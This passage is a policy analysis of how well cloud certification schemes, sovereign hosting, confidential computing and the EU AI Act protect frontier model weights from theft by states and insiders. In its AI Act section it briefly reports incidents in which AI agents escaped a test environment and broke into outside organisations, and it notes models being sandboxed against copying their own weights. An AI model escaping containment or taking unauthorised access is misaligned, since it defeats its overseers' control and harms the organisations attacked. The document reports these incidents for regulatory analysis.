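The cloud company secures the platform and the customer secures what it builds there. The developer supplies the weights but has no role in this division of work. An assessor may ask the cloud company whether it checked the weights' source and integrity, as the Australian ISM recommends, but no one has to ask how the developer protects its own copy. A developer can therefore reach government users at PROTECTED, or through a service with a C5 report, without undergoing either examination itself.

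OpenAI's American products have different security ratings depending on the delivery route. OpenAI lists the services it runs itself at FedRAMP Moderate. It lists its API and its coding tool, Codex, at FedRAMP High and IL5 when customers use them through AWS GovCloud, a part of AWS reserved for sensitive American workloads. IL5 is a US Defense Department level for sensitive unclassified information. The higher ratings reflect the environment in which the models run. OpenAI's researchers and training clusters are the same whichever product an agency buys.

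#### What happens to the weights on a platform

Because AWS keeps the platform's copy of the weights in separate accounts, a dishonest employee of the developer, or a spy using an employee's password, can't take that copy. The platform may also have better security than the developer, since large cloud companies have defended themselves against states for much longer. But a thief could now also bribe or impersonate the platform's administrators, and the developer's own copies are as exposed as before.

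On a rented training cluster, the weights also have the useful status of customer data. They lose it on a platform like Bedrock, where the developer is a supplier and the customer data is the department's. The cloud company has strong commercial reasons to look after a partner's most valuable property, and their contract presumably requires it to, but a government buyer isn't a party to that contract.

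The assessment also covers only certain regions. The 2025 C5 report for AWS covers 183 services in eight European regions and Singapore, according to SecHub's *AWS achieves 2025 C5 Type 2 attestation report with 183 services*. If AWS also runs a model in Virginia or Sydney, the report contains no evidence about the copies there. That gap doesn't matter to a German department whose documents stay in Frankfurt, but it matters for protecting the weights, because a thief could take any of the copies.

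Cloud platforms now hold some of the most capable models. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced on 30 November that approved American public-sector security teams could use Claude Mythos 5.2, along with two other models, in AWS GovCloud. Anthropic limits who may use Mythos because a model that finds software flaws could also help attackers. Anyone who stole the weights could ignore that limit, so the security of every platform running the model matters more than it would for an ordinary assistant.

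### A sovereign operator

A sovereign operator is a local company that runs a foreign provider's technology on separate infrastructure, under local law. The arrangement appeals to European governments because it offers familiar software with less risk of interference by a foreign court or ministry, and to American providers because it keeps them in a market that might otherwise close. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq describes a joint venture with a European partner as the realistic way for an American company to reach Union assurance level 3.

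#### Google and Thales in France and Germany

S3NS, a French company, is the most developed example. The defence group Thales owns a majority of it, and Google is thought to own about 20%, according to *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026). S3NS's main service, PREMI3NS, has its own computing, storage and networks, separate from Google's public cloud. S3NS runs the service, and Google's staff have no access to it.

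ANSSI granted PREMI3NS its SecNumCloud qualification on 17 December 2025. Thales' *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* names insurers, manufacturers, healthcare organisations and financial companies among the early users. S3NS had to meet 276 requirements, including some on encryption, access control and protection from foreign laws. The qualification covers the service that S3NS runs, but not the clusters on which Google trains its models.

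As far as is publicly known, Google's closed models weren't on PREMI3NS when Patience wrote in March 2026. Customers could rent Nvidia H100 chips and install a model themselves. S3NS planned to add parts of Google's AI platform in the second half of the year, initially with open models only. Gemini, Google's closed model, would follow "at some point in the future". Starting with open models avoids the risk of theft, since anyone can already download them. But Patience expects that whether Google's own models are available will be a deciding factor for organisations that want the most capable AI under European control.

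If S3NS does offer Gemini, it will probably need its own copy of the weights, because a model can run inside S3NS's closed environment only if its weights are there too. Sending each question out to Google's public cloud instead would defeat the purpose of S3NS's service. Google normally delivers a new service to S3NS's infrastructure, and customers can use it only after staff training, a security assessment and qualification by ANSSI. The whole process used to take about six months, and S3NS hopes to cut it to one.

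Thales plans a second site, in Germany. Google Cloud lists the German version of its isolated cloud as in preview, and Thales expects general availability by the end of 2026, according to its announcement on Aviation Defence Universe. Thales is designing the service to meet C5 and C3A, with the same technology and operating model as in France. Customers will be able to use one site as a backup for the other. This helps a hospital that needs uninterrupted service, but an organisation that keeps a closed model ready at both sites creates two more copies of it, one in each country.

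#### OpenAI and SAP in Germany

In September 2025, the German software company SAP and OpenAI announced OpenAI for Germany, an AI service for the country's public sector (SAP, 2025). It is to run on Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary that uses Microsoft's Azure technology. Delos Cloud (2024) says it owns the infrastructure and operates the platform, while Microsoft supplies the technology.

The partners planned to launch the service in 2026, according to OpenAI's announcement. They had apparently not announced a launch by early December, and there is no clear public account of where the weights will be. If the model runs on Delos Cloud's machines, a German company will hold a copy, and a C5 auditor examining the service could look at how Delos protects those machines. If Delos Cloud only passes questions on to a model that OpenAI or Microsoft runs elsewhere, Delos will not hold a copy, but German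 officials will still depend on an American company for every answer.

The German government could avoid the choice by buying from a European developer. However, it has withdrawn from one such project, with SAP and the French developer Mistral, as Gerke reported in *Rahmenvertrag vom Tisch* ("Framework contract off the table").

### Machines the government runs

Suppliers use "self-hosted" for two different arrangements. According to OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT Gov, an American agency installs OpenAI's chat application in its own Azure cloud account, on top of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The agency controls the application, its settings and its user accounts, but the model comes from Microsoft's service, so for the weights this is the platform route.

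In the other arrangement, the developer delivers the weights to machines the customer controls. The Canadian developer Cohere offers private deployments on a customer's premises or in an isolated part of a cloud, according to its *Sovereign AI in Germany*. Google also has a version of its cloud for networks with no outside connection. A department that buys such a system holds the weights itself, possibly on a network built for state secrets.

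When a department runs the model on local machines, cloud schemes have little relevance because there may be no outside cloud service to assess. In Australia, the department would treat the system as its own, have someone assess it against the Information Security Manual (ISM) and decide whether to authorise it. The developer might never see any of the department's documents, which removes the usual reason for examining the developer. The assessor would examine the local machines and, if the department is careful, where the model came from.

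This copy could be the best protected of all if it sits on a military network with guarded rooms, cleared staff and no internet connection, which comes closer to what RAND asks for at SL5 than most commercial data centres do. It could also be one of the worst protected if a small agency puts the model on an ordinary server and lets a contractor maintain it. The developer has to judge the security from outside and has few ways to check later whether it has changed.

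### Do local copies make theft more likely?

The case for local hosting grew stronger in June 2026, when an American order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer. Nobody in the United States can simply turn off a local operator's machines, so a department that uses them would at least have time to find a replacement.

The first argument against making another copy of the weights is that it raises the chance of theft. Suppose a developer has 20 copies of a model, each with an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one is stolen that year is then 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Adding another copy with the same protection raises this to about 19%. If the added copy is less well protected and has a 10% chance of being stolen, the total rises to about 26%.

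These percentages are invented, but they illustrate that the quality of the new site matters more than the extra copy itself. A developer that already serves customers from dozens of data centres can't object very convincingly to a well-defended one in Munich, though it has better grounds for objecting to 27 national operators of varying competence.

Thefts of different copies wouldn't be independent. A single stolen administrator password may open many copies held by the same company, so another copy there adds little risk. A copy at a different company adds more, because it gives a thief new staff to bribe and new systems to attack. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models came through outsiders with legitimate access, which suggests this difference matters, though these are only two cases.

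Local hosting usually means using another company's premises. A ministerial brief from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), prepared for a meeting with Anthropic's chief executive on 1 April, noted that Anthropic was so far building its own data centres only in the United States and bought space in other companies' buildings elsewhere. Renting space gives up less control than handing weights to a separate operator, since the developer can still run its own machines there, but the landlord's staff control physical access and the power supply.

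The same documents include a memorandum of understanding between Anthropic and the Australian government. It covers exchanges on AI safety and national security, forecasts of the infrastructure that advanced AI will need, and Australia's possible role as a "trusted regional hub". It is not legally binding and has no clause on protecting model weights. According to the brief, departments were expected to negotiate more detailed arrangements later. A government that wants to host advanced models could use those talks to offer security guarantees for them, which would give the developer more than any cloud certificate would.

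The objection to local hosting concerns lost oversight as well as extra copies. A developer that runs a model itself can watch for suspicious queries, repair a faulty safeguard overnight, and cut off a customer who misuses the model. At S3NS, managers told Patience that they would reject American requests for data and that Google had no technical means of reaching it alone. The same separation would stop Google from inspecting a copy of Gemini there or noticing that someone had taken it. Local control protects the customer by shutting the developer out, so a better contract or a more thorough audit can't give both sides everything they want.

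### Confidential computing as an answer

Cloud companies can reply that confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it, would in principle let a developer place weights on an operator's machine without letting the operator read them.

The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the operator. When the machine starts, its processor sets aside an isolated area and produces a signed statement of which software is running there. The developer's key server compares the statement with the approved version. If they match, it sends the decryption key directly into the isolated area, where the model can run. An administrator who copies the disk or the memory gets only encrypted data. The same method can hide the department's questions from the developer.

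This would be a real improvement on giving an operator an ordinary file, and suitable products are reaching sovereign clouds. In March 2026, confidential virtual machines were among the S3NS services awaiting qualification. A large model would also need the same protection on the AI chips that run it.

Confidential computing moves the disagreement from the weights to the key that decrypts them. If the developer's server has to release the key each time a machine restarts, the American government can order the developer to stop releasing it. The machines in Munich would then run until the next restart or until the key expired, giving the department days or weeks of independence. If the operator has the key, no foreign order can stop the model, but the operator's staff can decrypt the weights.

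As a compromise, the developer could leave a spare key with a trusted third party, such as a European court or central bank, with instructions to release it only if a foreign government cuts off the service. It could also split the key among several institutions so that none could use it alone. A key is much easier to guard than terabytes of weights on working machines. However, the developer would have to agree to this in advance, and its own government might treat the spare key as an export of the model.

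Physical access is another weakness. Chip makers design these protections mainly against hostile software and generally don't promise to stop someone who can open the machine and attach equipment to it. The operator has that access, and so does any intelligence service that can get a technician into the building. The isolated area can also have flaws, and a program running there can leak the weights if it contains a mistake. The department or its assessor would want to inspect that program. They could do so without seeing the weights, but only if the developer agreed to disclose the code.

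Even perfect confidential computing would protect only the copies of the weights it was applied to. Researchers need to open, alter and compare a model's weights, so a developer can't easily protect its research copies this way. A state that couldn't read the copy in Munich could still target the cluster in the United States, which the operator's assessor never visited.

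## Whether the assessed controls would stop a state from stealing weights

If a developer solved the scope problem by having everything assessed, including the training cluster, research storage, backups and every researcher's account, a clean report would be evidence about the security of the weights. How much protection it implied would depend on what the assessors look for and whether providers that satisfy them have kept intelligence services out.

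### Five measures compared with four schemes

Five of RAND's measures are specific enough to compare with the schemes: few central copies, strict limits on staff access, hardware that protects weights in use, limits on outgoing data, and defence against insiders. No one has published a mapping of these measures to Cyber Essentials, the ISM, C5:2026 or the "high" level of EUCS. The closest work is a comparison of FedRAMP High with SL5, which Thiergart and colleagues have promised for a later draft. The verdicts below are therefore interpretations of each scheme's wording, and the schemes' owners might disagree with them.

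The EUCS column is the least certain because the scheme isn't final and its detailed technical requirements are in a paywalled standard. The German version, DIN's *Three-level approach for a set of cybersecurity requirements for cloud services* (2026), costs €270. The column therefore relies on what is known of ENISA's drafts and on C5:2020, which the drafters used as a starting point. Codes marked with an asterisk are from C5:2020.

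| RAND's measure | Cyber Essentials | ISM | C5:2026 | EUCS "high" (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few central copies | Omitted | Omitted; recommends an asset record | Omitted | Probably omitted |
| Strict limits on staff access | Requires access based on need (E.4) | Recommends access based on need (ISM-1508) | Requires it for customer data (IDM-06*) | Probably as C5 |
| Hardware-protected use | Omitted | Omitted from the AI controls | Covered for customer data (OPS-32, OPS-33) | Probably omitted |
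| Limits on outgoing data | Omitted; E.1 concerns incoming connections | Recommends restricting traffic (ISM-1182), without a volume cap | Requires monitoring of container traffic (OPS-34, OPS-35), without a volume cap | Probably no volume cap |
| Defence against insiders | Omitted, apart from account rules | Recommends an insider programme (ISM-1625) | Requires staff checks and logs (HR-01*, IDM-06*) | Probably as C5 |

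#### Copies and access

At SL2, RAND wants a developer to search its network regularly for stray copies of the weights, or prevent anyone from making them. At SL3, employees can't make their own copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each authorised copy. Researchers at AI developers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, according to *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

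None of the four schemes appears to limit the number of copies of a model's weights. A Cyber Essentials Plus tester could examine a laptop that held a complete model, find its software up to date and its screen lock working, and have no reason to fail it.

The schemes do better on staff access, but they let the developer decide how many people get it. NCSC says accounts should give people access only to what they need for their role. A developer that decides 800 researchers need the weights can give all 800 access and still comply. RAND's SL3 benchmark caps access at 100 people who may run their own code on the weights through a channel with limited output, 50 who may work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who may copy them. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless access fell to the low tens of people, while others thought a cut that large was unnecessary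 or unworkable.

RAND proposes avoiding the disagreement by letting many people use a model without being able to read the file containing its weights. A researcher sends in data, and the software returns only the model's results. This is a considerable burden, because popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work need full access to the weights. None of the schemes requires developers to limit access this way.

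#### Hardware-protected use

The confidential computing criteria in C5:2026 (OPS-32 and OPS-33) come closest to RAND here. According to KolTEQ, they include penetration tests after certain events, but KolTEQ doesn't separate basic criteria from additional ones, which a provider can leave out of its audit.

RAND puts confidential computing at SL4 and sets stricter conditions than the German criteria do. The protected area must resist physical attack, create the encryption key itself and never release it, and run only audited code that can't output the weights. Current AI chips don't meet all of these conditions. They are weak against physical attack, and Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depend on the computer's main processor to isolate their memory. A thief might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone.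 A cloud company could probably meet the German criteria with chips that fall short of RAND's conditions.

#### Outgoing data

RAND suggests that at SL4 the hardware should limit all data leaving the protected machines to perhaps 5% of the model's size per year. For weights that take up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, the limit would be 100 gigabytes a year, and extracting a full copy would take 20 years.

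A thief may not need a full copy. RAND warns that models still perform decently at four bits per weight, which would cut this one to 500 gigabytes, and that a quarter of some models might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A thief who used the whole allowance could take that quarter, 125 gigabytes, in 15 months. RAND therefore advises developers to base the limit on an "effective" size no more than a tenth of the real one. A tenfold reduction would lower the allowance to 10 gigabytes a year, and the same theft would take twelve and a half years.

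No scheme in the table calls for anything like this calculation. ISM-1182 recommends allowing only the network traffic that the business needs, which closes many routes out, but a thief can use a permitted one. Monitoring under C5:2026 is less likely to detect the theft of a few hundred megabytes a day than a sudden transfer of terabytes.

#### Insiders

The ISM has the clearest recommendation on insiders, because ISM-1625 calls for a programme to deal with trusted people who misuse their access. ISM-2071, a new control from September 2025, also covers outsiders who pose as insiders. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, it recommends warning staff who handle account details about callers who try to trick them.

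RAND's version is more intrusive. At SL3, everyone with access to weights or sensitive systems goes through extensive screening every six months, and all staff learn to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases someone had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. SL4 bases its vetting on the American programme for people who work with nuclear weapons, though a private company may not be able to go that far. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting for SL5 but leave open whether any company can do it adequately without government help.

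### How far up RAND's scale the schemes reach

Cyber Essentials is close to RAND's SL1. Its 14-day deadline for fixing serious software flaws resembles RAND's two weeks at that level, and both accept text messages as a second login factor. But a certified organisation could still fall short of SL1, because RAND also expects it to encrypt the weights and log who opens them, and the scheme's five controls require neither. At SL3, RAND shortens the deadline for critical updates to two days for personal devices and seven for production systems.

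C5 and an IRAP assessment at PROTECTED are harder to match to a RAND security level. Both involve an outside examiner and cover much of what RAND lists at SL2, along with parts of SL3. RAND puts the measures in NIST SP 800-171, an American standard for contractors who hold sensitive government information, at SL3. This supports the estimate, since that standard has a similar purpose to C5 and IRAP. But RAND treats such standards as only part of a level, so a developer that met one would still need to put most of the level's other measures in place.

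SL4 also conflicts with the way most cloud services work. RAND doubts that a standard cloud service can isolate weights well enough, and requires any cloud arrangement to give the developer's hardware at least its own room. Large shared clouds have C5 reports and IRAP assessments at PROTECTED, so a buyer can't infer from either that such a room exists.

Some ISM controls resemble those in SL4, but they apply only to information classified above PROTECTED. In September 2025 ASD recommended keeping unauthorised cameras and recorders out of SECRET and TOP SECRET areas (ISM-2070). RAND bans phones and other devices near the weights for much the same reason. A developer assessed at PROTECTED could omit ISM-2070, and the assessor would have no grounds to object.

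### The attackers each scheme is meant for

The schemes' owners mostly don't claim to stop states. IASME says Cyber Essentials protects organisations from "the most common cyber attacks". *Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue*, by AWS, which holds C5, similarly describes C5 as a way to demonstrate security against common cyber-attacks. This is AWS's summary for customers, not BSI's definition, but BSI tells customers to decide whether a baseline level of security is enough for them. C5's aim changed little in the 2026 edition, which BSI aligned with the "substantial" level of EUCS rather than "high", according to Digital Policy Alert.

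The opening chapter of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Information security manual* (2026) doesn't name any attacker. ASD calls the controls a baseline, not an exhaustive list, and expects each organisation to add its own analysis. A developer that identified a foreign intelligence service as its main threat could therefore choose much stronger controls than the manual contains. ASD also warns that even the highest maturity level of the Essential Eight, its short list of priority measures, won't stop attackers who are willing and able to invest enough time, money and effort.

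Only the high level of EUCS is meant for attackers with significant skills and resources, and nobody can yet obtain that certificate.

### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

In June 2023 the US State Department noticed that someone was reading its email. The intruders were a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China. They had obtained a signing key, a secret that Microsoft's systems use to prove that a person has logged in, so they could forge that proof for other people's accounts and read their mail without a password. They entered the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to Beijing, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

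Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the email service checked logins let it work for government email too. Microsoft had also stopped replacing its consumer keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage, so a key that should have been retired was still valid two years later.

Exchange Online, the email service in question, had been assessed under several schemes. It is part of Office 365, which American agencies used under FedRAMP. ASD had certified Office 365 at PROTECTED in 2018, when ASD still kept its own list of certified cloud services. Microsoft also advertised IRAP and C5 reports for the suite. Cyber Essentials assesses organisations, and EUCS didn't exist, so neither could have provided the same kind of assurance about the service.

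These assessments may all have been accurate about what they covered. The key belonged to the consumer login system, which a government buying Office 365 would have had little reason to ask about. That system was somewhat like a research cluster behind a chat assistant, in that it was outside the product but could undermine the product's security.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated and concluded in an April 2024 report that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Microsoft could not establish how or when the group had obtained the key. The Board recommended a process for FedRAMP to re-examine authorised services after especially serious incidents.

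The use of stolen weights would be harder to detect than the use of the stolen key. The intruders had to connect to Microsoft's servers to use the key, which left records. Someone who has copied a model can run it on private machines, and the developer may see no further trace of it.

### Breaches in 2025

The American government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, so the public has had to rely more on companies' own accounts of later breaches.

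That October, F5, an American company that sells network equipment and cloud security services, disclosed that a state-backed group had gained long-term access to its systems. The group had downloaded source code and information about unfixed flaws from the environment where F5 develops its main product. F5 said it had found no evidence that the group reached its cloud services. An assessment limited to those services could therefore have been accurate even while the group was copying files from the development environment. Source code is much smaller than model weights and so easier to copy out, but the breach is otherwise the closest known parallel to the theft of a model from a research cluster.

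Oracle's case involved an apparent criminal, not a state. In March 2025 someone offered to sell login records that they claimed to have taken from Oracle's cloud. Oracle denied that anyone had breached Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, the service for which it obtains IRAP and C5 reports, and told customers in April that the intruder had taken usernames from two obsolete servers outside it. If that is right, the intruder breached older, weaker servers and not the assessed service. RAND warns of the same danger from forgotten copies of weights.

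The three cases show that a capable intruder can also target systems that an assessor's report doesn't cover. They can't show how often assessed services fail, because nobody publishes a list of repelled attacks.

### What baseline security is worth against a state

Defenders of these schemes can reply that the schemes stop common attacks and make others harder, and were never meant to stop every attack. The Australian government still relies on this argument, even though AI helps attackers work faster. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the Department of Home Affairs told agencies in a 2026 advisory to respond to attacks that take hours instead of days by fixing neglected fundamentals. The department expects a "vulnerability storm", in which AI makes known flaws and outdated systems more dangerous, according to Digital Watch's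 *Australia warns of serious frontier AI cyber risks*. This is a reasonable policy for hundreds of agencies with old software, but it isn't evidence about what would stop an intelligence service.

There is better evidence that the controls work against ordinary criminals. The UK government reports 92% fewer insurance claims from organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls, though careful organisations are also more likely to adopt them.

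Basic controls may also hinder states, because government hackers use simple methods when those work. In Operation Aurora, an attack disclosed in 2010, the intruders who stole trade secrets from Google and other American companies began by sending deceptive messages to chosen employees. If good login checks and prompt updates block such methods, a state has to use a flaw that nobody else knows about, and each use risks revealing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run basic security is important, partly because more advanced measures depend on it.

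But the extra cost is smaller than it looks. RAND gives the example of an unknown flaw in the Chrome browser that costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that uses it in ten operations spends $50,000 on each, and one that already has a stock of such flaws pays almost nothing more to attack another target. RAND also cites a case in which spyware infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company. US intelligence has assessed that several foreign agencies can break into US critical infrastructure, and RAND infers that the security requirements in those sectors do not reliably keep states out.

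Baseline security probably helps most against the routine operations that states run in large numbers, where an agency may move on to an easier target. A leading model's weights are unlikely to be a routine target, and an agency that wants them can't get the same model from a less careful company.

The best evidence that ordinary measures work against a state comes from the Microsoft case. The State Department caught Storm-0558 because it had paid for more detailed logs and written its own rule to flag unusual access to mail. Microsoft then shut the intruders out, which protected the emails they had not yet read. If a developer discovered a theft of weights in the same way, a month after the file was taken, shutting the intruders out would be too late to protect the weights.

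## Rules that address AI developers or their weights directly

A government can also protect model weights by placing duties on the companies that train the models, whether or not it buys anything from them. The EU has done this in the AI Act, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers who don't comply. The UK has published a voluntary code, which became the basis of a European standard. The Act and the code address the protection of weights more directly than the cloud schemes do, but outsiders have fewer ways to check whether a developer follows them.

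### Article 55 of the AI Act

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the main duties of these models' providers, including the duty, in force since 2 August 2025, to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

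*Recital 115*, in the Act's introduction, explains what this means. It lists dangers including accidental leaks, unauthorised access and model theft, and suggests remedies including securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. The protection should last for the model's whole lifecycle, "if appropriate". Unlike C5, the Act treats the weights themselves as something to protect.

The Act also applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This matters because the most advanced capabilities are mainly developed outside the EU, as the European Commission acknowledged in its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI. The duty still applies if an American developer keeps its training cluster in Texas or leaves the cluster out of a description of its service.

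"Adequate" is vague, however. Until an official European standard covers these duties, a provider may rely on an approved code of practice to show that it complies. A provider that doesn't follow the code has to convince the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

### The Code of Practice

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its security rules are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of three chapters, and the Future of Life Institute has a copy online. The experts assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties, but warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models unless the Commission updated it.

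#### The attacker

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The goal must also take account of what the developer's models can do now and will likely be able to do soon.

The list doesn't mention states. The last category should normally include them, because a developer of a leading model would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect interest from foreign intelligence services. But the developer initially makes that judgement itself, and the Code sets no minimum comparable to RAND's SL4. A developer could therefore commit to stopping only criminals and dishonest employees, and fully meet that goal while remaining an easy target for a state.

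#### The measures

The Code's detailed measures cover all five of the RAND measures that the cloud schemes mostly omit or apply only to customer data.

| RAND's measure | What signatories commit to | What they decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Few central copies | A secure register of every device and location that stores weights; alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device | How many copies to keep |
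| Strict limits on staff access | Approval only for people and software that need access, with a review at least every six months | How many people need it |
| Hardware-protected use | Decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing "as appropriate" | When confidential computing is appropriate |
| Limits on outgoing data | Hardened interfaces to the weights, for example with a limit on the rate of output | The limit, and whether to cap other traffic |
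| Defence against insiders | Background checks, training in how to recognise threats, and periodic tests of staff integrity | How deep the checks go |

Stored weights also need encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys in a dedicated security chip. Only necessary staff may enter data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and the developer must inspect these sites regularly for unauthorised people and devices.

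In the German example, a researcher could copy the next model from a training cluster without appearing in a C5 audit. Under the Code, the developer would have to run a background check on this researcher, confirm every six months that they still need access, and receive an alert if they copied the weights to a personal laptop. These steps would make theft considerably harder, but they wouldn't stop a patient insider with approved access to a managed machine.

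The measures apply to "unreleased" weights. The sensible reading is that this includes the private weights of models already on sale, because signatories must keep protecting a model until they publish its weights for download or securely delete them.

The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. Signatories must run models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to stop a model from copying its own weights elsewhere. Australia's ISM recommends human approval before an AI application moves data out of a system, but the cloud schemes otherwise do little to address the risk of a model taking its own weights.

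#### Ways to do less

Signatories may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objective. They may also phase in protection as a model becomes more capable, so an early training snapshot may get less protection than a late one. Both allowances are reasonable, since a fixed list would soon be out of date and an early snapshot is worth little.

A broader exemption applies to any model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that stealing the weaker model adds little danger to the public when a better one is free, but the developer would still lose valuable property. The exemption covers more models as open models improve, and the Code doesn't specify how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology.

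#### Outside review

The Code requires regular security reviews by an independent outside party only where the developer's own expertise is inadequate, and then "as appropriate" to the risk. A large developer with hundreds of security staff will probably consider its expertise adequate. Signatories must also arrange frequent simulated attacks, but their own employees may carry these out. The Code's controls for weights are much better than those in IRAP or C5, but its arrangements for testing them are weaker, because an IRAP assessment or a C5 audit always involves an outside examiner.

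The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, provides the other check. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends the Office a Model Report that describes the Security Goal, all the security measures, and how far they match international standards or guidance. The Code cites RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example of such guidance. The signatory must attach any outside security reviews it can share without breaking confidentiality, and must normally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

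This gives one public authority much of the information a careful buyer would want, including details of the training environment. But a developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late, and the interim version doesn't have to describe security. The developer may also remove material if the national security laws that apply to it require this, so an American order could keep some details from European officials.

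A signatory must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and the Code lists the exfiltration of weights as an example. Under C5 and the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, a provider might never have to disclose a theft of weights that left customers' data untouched. But the report required by the Code goes to the authorities, and a government department using the model might not hear about it.

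### Signatories and enforcement

About 26 companies signed the Code at the start, according to Kroet (2025), while Meta refused, arguing that it restricts innovation. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one relevant to model weights. Neither Meta nor any of the large Chinese developers is on the list.

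Signing is voluntary and has no deadline, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, but Article 55 applies to Meta just as it does to Google. Signing changes how a company proves that it complies. Non-signatories can expect more requests for information and have to supply more detail, according to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026).

#### Powers since August 2026

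For the first year, the AI Office could only ask developers to cooperate. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and require changes. In the most serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a company that withholds information or refuses access to a model. Christoph calculates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet.

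If a developer under investigation offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. This power could be especially useful for protecting weights. For instance, a developer could promise to cap outgoing traffic from its training cluster, a measure the Code mentions only as an example, and the Commission could make it an obligation for that company.

The AI Office still prefers to begin with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer who knows that copies of a model are stored on unprotected servers could be a better source than the developer's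 own report.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions on Article 55. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* ("EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices").

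The AI Office has few people for this work. Only 40 of its 140 staff dealt with AI safety before it gained its new powers, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's lead drafters had recommended 100 for the safety unit alone. The Office's power to evaluate models mainly covers access to the model, through an interface or the source code, which gives officials little evidence of whether data centre guards would detect an intruder.

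Later changes to the AI Act have not weakened these rules. The European Commission announced that a 2026 amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed the separate rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

#### Models that are still in the laboratory

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Read literally, this exclusion could keep the training environment outside Article 55 until release, even though a late training snapshot stolen a month earlier would be almost the same as the finished model.

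The AI Office's first major investigation has raised this question. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their AI agents broke into outside organisations. One OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the office found these insufficient. Constantin (2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*) reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. The Commission was questioning both companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

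The Commission has good arguments for a broader reading. Article 55 requires providers to reduce risks that arise from a model's development as well as its sale, and providers must notify the Commission while still developing a model that meets the threshold. Once a model is on the market, the duty to protect it should also cover identical copies in research storage, because a thief gains the same thing from any of them.

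The exemption is a bigger problem for models that never go on sale. If developers keep their best systems for internal research, as Thiergart and colleagues expect, the most valuable weights could have the least legal protection. Signatories have promised to protect models throughout development, but it is unclear whether the Commission could fine them for breaking that promise where the Act doesn't apply.

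### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It contains 13 principles for organisations that develop or operate AI systems. ETSI, a European standards body, based a technical specification (TS 104 223) on the code in April 2025, and later a full European standard (EN 304 223).

Two of the principles concern model assets. Developers should keep a complete inventory of their assets, track versions, and protect everything listed. They should also control access to models, data and training systems, and develop and tune models in dedicated environments where people have only the access they need. Cyber Essentials requires neither an inventory nor a separate training environment, so a developer that followed the UK code would protect its weights considerably better than one that held only the certificate.

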